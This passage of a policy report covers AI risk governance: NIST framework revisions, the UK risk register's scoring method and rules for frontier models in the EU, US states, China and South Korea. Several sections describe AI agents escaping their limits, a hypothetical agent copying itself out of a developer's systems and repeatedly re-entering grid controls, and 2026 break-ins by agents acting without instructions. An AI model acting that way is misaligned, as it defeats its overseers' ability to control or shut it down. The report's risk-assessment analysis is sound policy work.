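The draft recommends that developers predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure its dangerous abilities and deal with the risk before release. It also recommends that they watch for misuse after release and respond to it. The second draft has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. NIST also added advice for other firms in the supply chain and invited comments until 15 March 2025.

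This guidance deals with the question the hospital could not answer. The hospital knows its patients, but the vendor knows what its model can do and can test whether it will help with weapons. Guidance on misuse fits poorly with cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, though, because no person wanted it to happen.

### What the Trump administration removed and kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the order's reporting duties for developers. The framework stayed in place because it is based on an Act of Congress, which a president can't revoke. NIST also left the generative AI profile on its website.

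In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept much of the institute's work on dangerous AI abilities. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

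The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST, the plan instructed the agency to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan presented the revision as a way to protect free speech and American values, which makes it part of the wider dispute over rules on false information.

The instruction fits version 1.0 badly, because that document does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". NIST recommends measuring the environmental impact of AI, but does not mention the climate. Version 1.0 does refer to diversity, equity and inclusion, most prominently in a recommendation that organisations prioritise them when managing AI risks. The generative AI profile is a more obvious target, since it lists disinformation campaigns and environmental damage among its twelve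 risks.

The framework would still cover bias without the words on diversity, because version 1.0 separately recommends evaluating fairness and bias. The hospital could follow that recommendation and discover that its chatbot failed patients with limited English. But the deleted recommendation might have helped too, because staff who work with interpreters every day are more likely to think of checking the chatbot's results for those patients separately.

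The Action Plan also asked the renamed centre to test the most capable models for national security risks, together with agencies that understand weapons and cyberattacks. And it called for research on controlling AI systems. NIST's own documents and the plan treat the main categories very differently:

| Category | Framework 1.0 (2023) | Generative AI profile (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
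| Bias | One of the seven traits | Listed | Delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion |
| False information | Not named | Listed | Delete references to misinformation |
| Environment | Something to measure | Listed | Delete references to climate change |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Passing mention | Listed | Test the most capable models |
| CBRN weapons | Not named | Listed | Test the most capable models |
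| Loss of control | Be able to shut systems down | Not listed | Fund research on control |

The plan's choices don't follow the evidence of harm. Discrimination by AI had the longest record of victims of any category in the table, while no one was known to have used AI to carry out a biological attack. The administration gave priority to national security threats, which may be reasonable for rare disasters that no hospital or employer could prevent alone. That is a reason to add tests for weapons, but the administration could have done so without deleting anything.

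NIST's later work has followed the plan's priorities. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, so it is much broader than the security section of version 1.0. NIST has since issued its draft on uplift studies.

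NIST has also worked on AI testing in general. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft with a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own needs. The hospital could use such a method to plan its 500 test conversations. It would learn little from a standard medical exam for AI models about how a model handles frightened patients typing in a second language.

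Loss of control entered NIST's work through incident response. Because of the Action Plan, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". The practices on control incidents followed in October, after the summer's break-ins. By then NIST was advising developers on what to do when AI agents escape their limits, a risk that neither version 1.0 nor the list of twelve had named.

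### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It makes "super intelligence" the preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence", in the federal government's official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that existing laws stay as they are. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

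The new term makes official documents harder to understand. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and many of their worries about loss of control concern such systems. In federal documents, the term now also covers a hospital's chatbot. A reader who sees "SI risk" can't tell from the name whether it means losing control of a superhuman system or a chatbot misjudging a patient's symptoms. The Act that created the framework still refers to artificial intelligence, so NIST's documents now use a different term from the law they implement. NIST had also long used "SI" for the International System of Units.

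The former AI Safety Institute has changed its name again. It appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comments. The illustration in the announcement still lists Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under its numbering rules, NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision. It had promised a formal review by 2028, so the draft is early.

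The draft's treatment of bias and the environment will matter more than whether it omits the three phrases. If NIST keeps the fairness trait and the recommendation to measure environmental impact, organisations can continue to manage those risks under other names. Without them, an organisation that relied only on the framework might never look for such harms.

### Who uses the framework, and whether it reduces harm

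By January 2025, the State Department had published a guide to applying the framework to human rights, and Japanese and Arabic translations were available, according to NIST (2025). The translations show interest in the framework, but they don't show that organisations use it. There is no reliable count of users because the framework is voluntary and nobody has to tell NIST that they follow it. An organisation can also say that it uses the framework after adopting only a few of the 72 outcomes.

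Some lawmakers have given NIST's advice legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing that it found the problem through its own review and substantially followed the generative AI profile or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 Act would have offered comparable protection, but the state replaced it. A change to NIST's list of risks can therefore affect what a careful company does to protect itself in court, even though NIST can't give companies orders.

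Whether the framework reduces harm is unknown. In 2023 NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure real improvements in AI systems, and encouraged users to evaluate their own results in the meantime. No published evaluation seems to have shown that organisations using the framework cause less harm than similar ones that don't.

Researchers could test whether the framework reduces a common harm. Suppose hospitals using the framework miss 22 of every 1,000 emergencies, and other hospitals miss 30. A study would need about 6,200 emergencies in each group, or a year's cases from a dozen or so hospitals like the one above, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In practice it would need more, because hospitals differ in many other ways. Careful hospitals are also more likely to adopt the framework, so a simple comparison would make it look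 more effective than it is. A fairer test would randomly choose some hospitals to be offered help with the framework a year before the others.

Researchers could study whether developers who use the framework test their models better or stop dangerous releases more often, but not whether it prevents an engineered pandemic, because there would be no cases to count. Even if those developers did better, the framework might not be the reason. NIST warns that using it will not by itself create the right culture or incentives.

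### The missing risk tolerance

The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which critics of risk management see as its central weakness. One hospital could accept 30 missed emergencies a year and another 300, and both could complete every step of the framework. Kaminski's complaint about organisations assessing themselves applies here, since the same managers choose the limit, run the tests and decide whether the results are good enough.

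NIST's reason is that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use, the law and the organisation's resources, and changes over time. A mistake that would be trivial in a music app could kill someone in a hospital, so no single limit could suit both. NIST tells organisations to follow any limits that their industry or the law already sets, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none.

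This is a good reason not to set one universal limit, and a standards agency would have little authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Having no universal limit also works tolerably well for the hospital, which already answers to medical regulators, professional bodies and courts. Some of them would probably intervene if the hospital accepted 300 missed emergencies a year.

The reason is much weaker for a company that develops frontier models. It has few established limits to follow, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither its customers nor its employees. NIST's instruction to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" comes close to a limit, but the framework doesn't define a catastrophe or specify how likely one has to be. A developer that estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could conclude either that the risk is present or that it is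 acceptably small.

NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people can't settle what level of risk to tolerate. Frontier models are probably the clearest example. The framework can still help their developers keep records, run tests and decide who may halt a release, but someone outside the company has to set the limit on risk.

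## AI in national risk assessments

Many governments produce national risk assessments, in which officials rank dangers as different as floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts to decide what to prepare for. AI now appears in several of these assessments, mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. Few governments have tried to score it as a danger of its own.

### How British officials score a risk

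The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains the assessment method, which covers the first steps of the risk-management cycle.

Each risk is assigned to a government department, whose staff write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is two weeks of floods in a large urban area, with electricity and telephones out for several weeks.

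Staff then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, they consider what attackers want to do, what they can do, and how vulnerable their targets are.

Officials also score the risk's impact in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine the scores into one. Outside experts challenge the results. Officials then plot the risk on a grid, with lines around the dot to show their uncertainty.

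| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Comparing dots can mislead a reader because attacks are scored over two years and accidents over five. An event with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years and a 10% chance within five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident.

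Many disasters have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so officials prepare for those consequences instead of writing a separate plan for every risk. For example, a hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a hacker cuts off its electricity.

### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks, such as antibiotic resistance, are lasting pressures that wear down a country's economy, security or way of life. Antibiotic resistance does harm every year, and it would make a pandemic deadlier because more patients would die of bacterial infections that followed the virus.

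The government stopped assessing chronic risks in the register after the 2020 edition. Officials argue that probabilities work less well for widespread, lasting problems. Antibiotic resistance, for example, has no single date on which it might happen.

The British government treats AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one, although AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Job losses could build up over a decade, but the main attack on Hugging Face lasted only days.

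### AI in the British register, 2023 to 2026

The UK officially classified AI as a chronic risk in August 2023, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. The UK government's *Foreword* to that year's risk register named AI as a technology that brings opportunities and "a number of risks".

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, another official paper from 2023, helps to explain why AI did not get its own dot. It judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. This forecast was good for fraud and cyberattacks, but it went no further than 2025. It fits the break-ins of 2026 less well because no person had decided to attack.

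The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the 2023 register a step in the right direction but criticised it for leaving AI out of the acute risks. It also wanted officials to look 15 to 25 years ahead when assessing chronic risks, and to include extreme ones.

The next edition, published in January 2025, listed eleven main changes, none of which concerned AI. It said that AI might, for example, increase harmful misinformation and, "if handled improperly", make the economy less competitive. Improper handling could mean adopting AI too slowly as well as adopting it carelessly.

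The UK government published a much fuller account, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, one of which is the use and capability of AI. The analysis draws on workshops about possible futures and maps how each risk could affect others, but gives no scores. The four pages on AI cover biased decisions, privacy, copyright, disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, sexual images of children, job losses and energy use. A diagram also includes the possibility that frontier AI might help to design biological weapons. Bias is prominent, although Britain's AI institute had dropped it from its own work earlier that year.

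Those pages do not mention loss of control. The closest they come is a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures. The document covers a longer period than the register, as the think tank had asked, but its long-term questions about AI concern jobs and an arms race between countries.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that the science department's own AI risk register included such scenarios, but he did not promise that the next register would. The department does not appear to have published its register, so outsiders can't check how likely or severe officials think those scenarios are.

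The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still classes AI as a chronic risk. The government says it monitors how AI affects the other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

Several of the new entries cover harms that AI could worsen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes three of them, on cyberattacks against data centres, water companies and the police. All three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which can mean up to 200 deaths. Another new entry, on interference in democracy, includes a worsening "online information space", so false information is now among the acute risks, with AI as one possible cause.

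### The United States, Canada and Singapore

US intelligence agencies report to Congress each year on threats to the country, describing them in prose rather than placing them on a grid. In the 2025 assessment, they treated AI mainly as a field in which China wanted to overtake the United States and as a tool that China's military could use for deception and cyberattacks. Because the assessment focuses on foreign threats, an accident at an American AI company would largely fall outside its scope.

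Governments can also drop subjects from these assessments. The Standing's *Gabbard's 2026 threat assessment drops climate and foreign election-interference analysis* (2026) reports that the March 2026 US edition omitted the usual analysis of climate and the environment, as well as of foreign election interference. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that the agencies had found no evidence of foreign threats to the midterm elections. Critics accused her of shaping the document to suit the White House. Four months later, British officials added interference in democracy to their own list.

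In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for an assessment of events that could set back civilisation worldwide. RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. RAND's researchers assessed AI as a separate risk, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They warned that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave people without power over their future. They could use physical evidence of past events to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but they had no such record for AI.

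Canada's cyber security agency said in its assessment for 2025 and 2026 that AI was making attacks easier to carry out and more precise. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight group, surveyed people inside and outside government about 35 possible disruptions. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked in the top ten for likelihood and impact combined. The scores record opinions, as in the World Economic Forum's survey, and the group did not present them as predictions.

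Singapore's 2025 terrorism assessment considers AI as an aid to extremists. It describes young Singaporeans who had turned to chatbots after radicalising themselves online.

| Country | Document | Date | How AI appears | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Risk Register | July 2026 | A factor in other risks, especially cyberattacks | Likelihood and impact, 1–5 |
| UK | Chronic Risks Analysis | July 2025 | A risk of its own, from bias to biological weapons | None |
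| US | Annual Threat Assessment | March 2025 | Competition with China; deception and cyberattacks | None |
| US | RAND assessment | October 2024 | A catastrophic risk of its own | Numbers only where the evidence allows |
| Canada | National Cyber Threat Assessment | October 2024 | A factor in cyberattacks | Likelihood in words |
| Canada | Disruptions on the Horizon | 2024 | A disruption of its own | Survey scores |
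| Singapore | Terrorism Threat Assessment | July 2025 | A tool for extremists | Threat level in words |

AI is more likely to have its own entry in documents that don't have to guide an emergency response. A foresight study can include a danger whose probability is unknown, but an emergency planner needs to know what to prepare for.

### An AI-enabled attack on the power grid

If British officials wanted to score an attack in which hackers use AI agents to break into the electricity network's control systems, they would already have a scenario in the 2025 register. In it, a cyberattack shuts down the whole transmission system in winter. Everyone without a backup generator loses power at once, and water, fuel and telephone networks start to fail. Engineers reconnect many customers within a few days, but full restoration could take a week, or months for some services if equipment is damaged.

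The published score for this attack is not very useful because officials averaged it with other cyberattacks on infrastructure, some much milder, to protect sensitive information. The average is a moderate impact (3) and a likelihood of 5–25% (4). National power failure from any cause is plotted separately, with a catastrophic impact (5) and a likelihood of 1–5% (3). A successful AI-enabled attack would do similar damage, so its impact should also be 5.

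Officials could first estimate the likelihood without AI. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a capable group will make a serious attempt in the next two years, and a 10% chance that the attempt will succeed. The likelihood is 20% × 10% = 2%, which scores 3. If AI doubles the chance of an attempt but doesn't raise the chance of success, the likelihood rises to 4% and the score stays at 3. If AI also raises the chance of success to 15%, the likelihood is 6% and the score becomes 4.

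AI could therefore double a risk without moving its dot, and readers of the register wouldn't notice. The real figures are also very uncertain. Chris Few (2026), in *Evidence to ESNZ Parliamentary Committee meeting of 3 June 2026*, points out that the line around the dot for national power failure runs from 0.2% to 25%, more than a hundredfold range. Few, who worked on cyber risk at the energy regulator and at National Grid, adds that even this range may be too narrow, because one successful attack may lead to many more and the score covers only a single failure.

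### Loss of control on the same grid

Now suppose an AI agent copies itself, unasked, out of a British developer's systems and spreads to computers abroad. Officials would lack much of what they had for the power grid:

| Input | AI-enabled attack on the power grid | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A nationwide power cut in winter | No agreed version; it could last a week or be permanent |
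| Period | Two years | Unclear, since no person intends harm but the agent behaves like an attacker |
| Intent | Intelligence on hostile states and criminals | Little evidence of how often agents would try this outside tests |
| Capability | Past attacks and tests of AI models | Tests that an agent may recognise as tests |
| Vulnerability | Engineers can inspect the network's control systems | Depends on security at many companies, some of them abroad |
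| Impact | Past blackouts, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025 | No past case, and no known recovery time |

The first gap causes most of the others. To write a reasonable worst case, officials have to discard the highly unlikely versions of a risk, but nobody knows which versions of loss of control are highly unlikely. If they include permanent loss of control, they may be planning for something that can't happen, but if they don't, they leave out the version that worries researchers most.

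The scales would also hide large differences between risks. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people can receive the top impact score, so a severe flood could get the same impact score as the end of civilisation. At the low end of the likelihood scale, a chance of one in 600 scores the same as one in a million. These limits do little harm when officials compare storms, but they make the grid a poor guide to catastrophic AI risks.

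Officials could still score a smaller case, such as an AI agent under test that breaks into a hospital network and takes staff ten days to remove. The register already has an entry for cyberattacks on health care, which would help officials estimate the impact. The summer's break-ins make the scenario plausible, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it would happen. Adding the scenario to the register would make a department responsible for planning for it, without officials first having to settle whether a permanent loss of control is possible.

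### What the assessments have changed

In the British system, each acute risk has a responsible department, which must identify the serious risks in its field and make sure that plans exist for response and recovery. AI's clearest effect on this system is a new evidence requirement. According to the guide to the 2026 register, departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with their acute risks and make them worse. The department responsible for power cuts, for example, can't leave AI to the science department. The requirement's effect depends on the quality of the evidence, most of which remains classified.

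The same arrangement looks much weaker for loss of control. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, gave a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to a question about how the government coordinated its preparations. He described the AI Security Institute's research on whether models can evade human control and how readily they misbehave, and mentioned up to £27 million for research on making AI follow people's goals. That research could supply some of the inputs missing from the grid, but he named no emergency plan, exercise or coordinating body.

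Exercises for related dangers are more advanced. The government plans to rehearse for a sophisticated cyberattack on the energy system by the end of 2026, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK unveils cyber strategy to protect energy infrastructure as threats intensify* (2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will practise in 2027 for hybrid attacks on Britain. It also reports £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. That money would help against an AI-assisted biological attack, but it is part of a wider biosecurity effort that began before most of these documents mentioned AI.

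*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on preparing for emergencies, has one paragraph about AI in its section on the risks facing Britain. The paragraph mentions jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and in it the government promises to "continue to explore the challenges". The report goes into more detail about a national pandemic exercise and a review of 23 emergency capabilities.

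Including a risk in the register doesn't guarantee good preparation either. The register includes severe space weather, such as a solar storm that damages satellites and power networks. But the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that exercises to test response plans had been limited, and that central government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond.

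### The argument over worst-case scenarios

Covid-19 is the critics' best example of how a national risk assessment can go wrong. Before 2023, the British government based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that officials should stop relying on single scenarios. Officials had correctly ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but their planning focused too much on the effects of a flu-like disease and too little on stopping a different one from spreading.

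AI makes this problem worse, because nobody can be sure which failure to plan for. The register's short time frame is another weakness. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, described the register as a list of events likely to occur in the next two to five years. A model's abilities can change a lot within two years, so an estimate based on past incidents may soon be out of date. A five-year limit also excludes dangers that are further off but need work now.

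Officials have good reasons to keep the method. Common scales let them compare a flood with a cyberattack when money is short, and leaving out the least plausible scenarios keeps preparations proportionate. They also accept that no assessment can foresee everything, so they prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

That last argument is convincing for a power cut that AI helped to cause, since generators and water tankers would be as useful as in any other power cut. It is weaker when the cause keeps acting, because the right response then depends on what is causing the damage, as it did with Covid-19. If an agent breaks back into the control systems after every repair, engineers need a way to stop it as well as restore the power.

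The government is reviewing its method to allow for several scenarios per risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. For loss of control, this could mean one scenario that staff end in a day, one that lasts for months and one with no known end. Officials could plan for all three even if they could estimate the likelihood of only the first.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) already takes a similar approach to AI policy in general. Its five futures range from slower progress than expected to a rapid take-off with "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Policymakers can check whether a plan would work in each future without deciding which is most likely. But they can't use the scenarios to decide whether AI should get more money than flood defences, which is the kind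 of choice the grid is for.

Even with more scenarios, governments would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Latvia's State Chancellery includes a risk tolerance matrix in its national catalogue of 48 threats. According to Few, nobody in Britain has defined how much cyber risk energy companies may accept on the public's behalf. He suggests that the government start with a clear objective, such as preventing any cyberattack on energy systems from costing the country more than £1 billion. Companies would then propose ways to meet it, and the regulator and ministers would decide what to pay for. Neither minister who answered questions about loss of control mentioned a comparable limit for AI developers.

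## Laws and codes for the most capable models

The EU, South Korea and several American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to look for catastrophic risks, but largely let them decide how much risk to accept. No government appears to have set a limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer may create. Unlike earlier AI rules, these laws apply to a model whatever people later use it for.

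### From four tiers of use to a threshold for models

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by use into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A government scores citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High risk | An employer ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and checks before sale |
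| Limited risk | A chatbot talks to customers | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A filter removes spam | No new duties |

Under this scheme, a company selling a CV-scoring tool would have had to manage the risk of bias, but one selling a general chatbot would only have had to disclose that it was software, even if the chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out, and they added a chapter on the models themselves.

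The final Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The developer of such a model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

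The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers can estimate the number in advance:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than is typical for that amount of computation. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group.

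The threshold is practical because a developer knows before training whether its model will cross it. But it measures how much computation went into training a model rather than how dangerous the model is. A developer with better methods can get the same abilities with less computation, and many recent models gain ability by working longer on each question, which the formula doesn't count.

### What applies in the EU at the end of 2026

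| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Start in August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
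| Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Rules against biased hiring tools, where the evidence of harm is strongest, will therefore start more than two years after rules on catastrophic risks from general-purpose models.

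Under the EU AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. Most of those developers are American, and an EU fine on one of them could lead to a trade dispute.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

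The Act's duties on systemic risk are short and general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. More than two dozen companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

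The safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or making an attack much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
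| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The definition of loss of control is close to the UN panel's. It is much wider than the International AI Safety Report's because it doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Harmful manipulation is a narrower category than false information because it excludes honest mistakes.

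Bias and false statements have a lesser role in the Code. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists "discriminatory bias" and a tendency to hallucinate among the behaviours a developer should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could therefore conclude that discrimination by its model is, or is not, a systemic risk.

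Suppose a developer has trained a new model and is assessing the risk of cyber offence. It would go through these steps:

1. Identify the risk and write scenarios. In one, a criminal group uses the model to shut down hospitals.
2. Analyse it. Staff review past attacks, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers let the model attack 20 simulated company networks, and it breaks into three without help.
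3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company had written down that it would not release a model that could break into five or more, which leaves a margin for abilities that the tests missed.
4. Add safeguards. The company blocks requests for help with attacks, watches for suspicious use and secures the model against theft. If the risk were still too high, it would have to delay or restrict the release.
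5. Report. Before the release, the company sends the EU's AI Office its results and its reasons for going ahead.
6. Monitor. It keeps testing after release and reports serious incidents. If the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days to send a first report.

The company set the limit of five networks itself. The Code requires it to justify the limit but doesn't specify one. This is still an advance on the NIST framework, which doesn't require a company to show its limit to any outsider. The AI Office can question the limit, demand more tests and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. It is unclear whether the Office would do so over a disagreement about whether the limit should be five networks or two.

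### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer over a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

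SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still focuses on large models but relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework.

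The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines by size and by cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
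- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes bias, however many people it affects. If a model unfairly rejected a million job applicants, nobody would die in a single incident and no property would be damaged. The definition also excludes false information and, less obviously, many cyberattacks. If a criminal closely directs a model while it shuts down a country's hospitals, the attack may not count because it has human oversight. The agents in the break-ins of summer 2026 acted without instructions, but those break-ins also fall outside the definition because they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

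An assessor would also miss harm that is spread across several incidents. If agents cause $200 million of damage in each of ten unrelated incidents, the total is $2 billion, yet no incident reaches the threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents, no duty to report near misses, and no way to raise the alarm early for harms that would be irreversible. The lack of near-miss reporting is the most serious of these gaps, because near misses are the main evidence anyone will have before a catastrophe.

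New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used a different definition, covering harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring its terms into line with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois went further in 2026 with what Senator Wiener's office describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

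A federal bill also draws on the Californian definition. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But its weapons clause adds cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, which could extend the definition to cover a criminal who directs every step of a cyberattack. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

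### China and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both the older and newer categories of risk. Version 1.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased or unreliable output, and those that come from its use, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and the spread of false information. It also includes the possibility of a future AI system gathering resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. Version 2.0, published a year later, puts more emphasis on weapons and loss of control, and adds wider effects on jobs, the environment and society.

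The framework is guidance, but Chinese companies must also follow binding rules on generative AI. Since August 2023, providers have had to take steps against discrimination and avoid producing false information. The same rules ban content that undermines state power, an outcome that American critics of misinformation policy fear.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines both European approaches. One part regulates "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan decisions. Another requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to prepare for safety incidents. The Act doesn't list those risks. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

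| | EU Code | California and New York | China's framework 2.0 | South Korea's rule for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | No threshold | At least 10^26 |
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named | Named | Developer identifies risks |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Named | Developer identifies risks |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Developer identifies risks |
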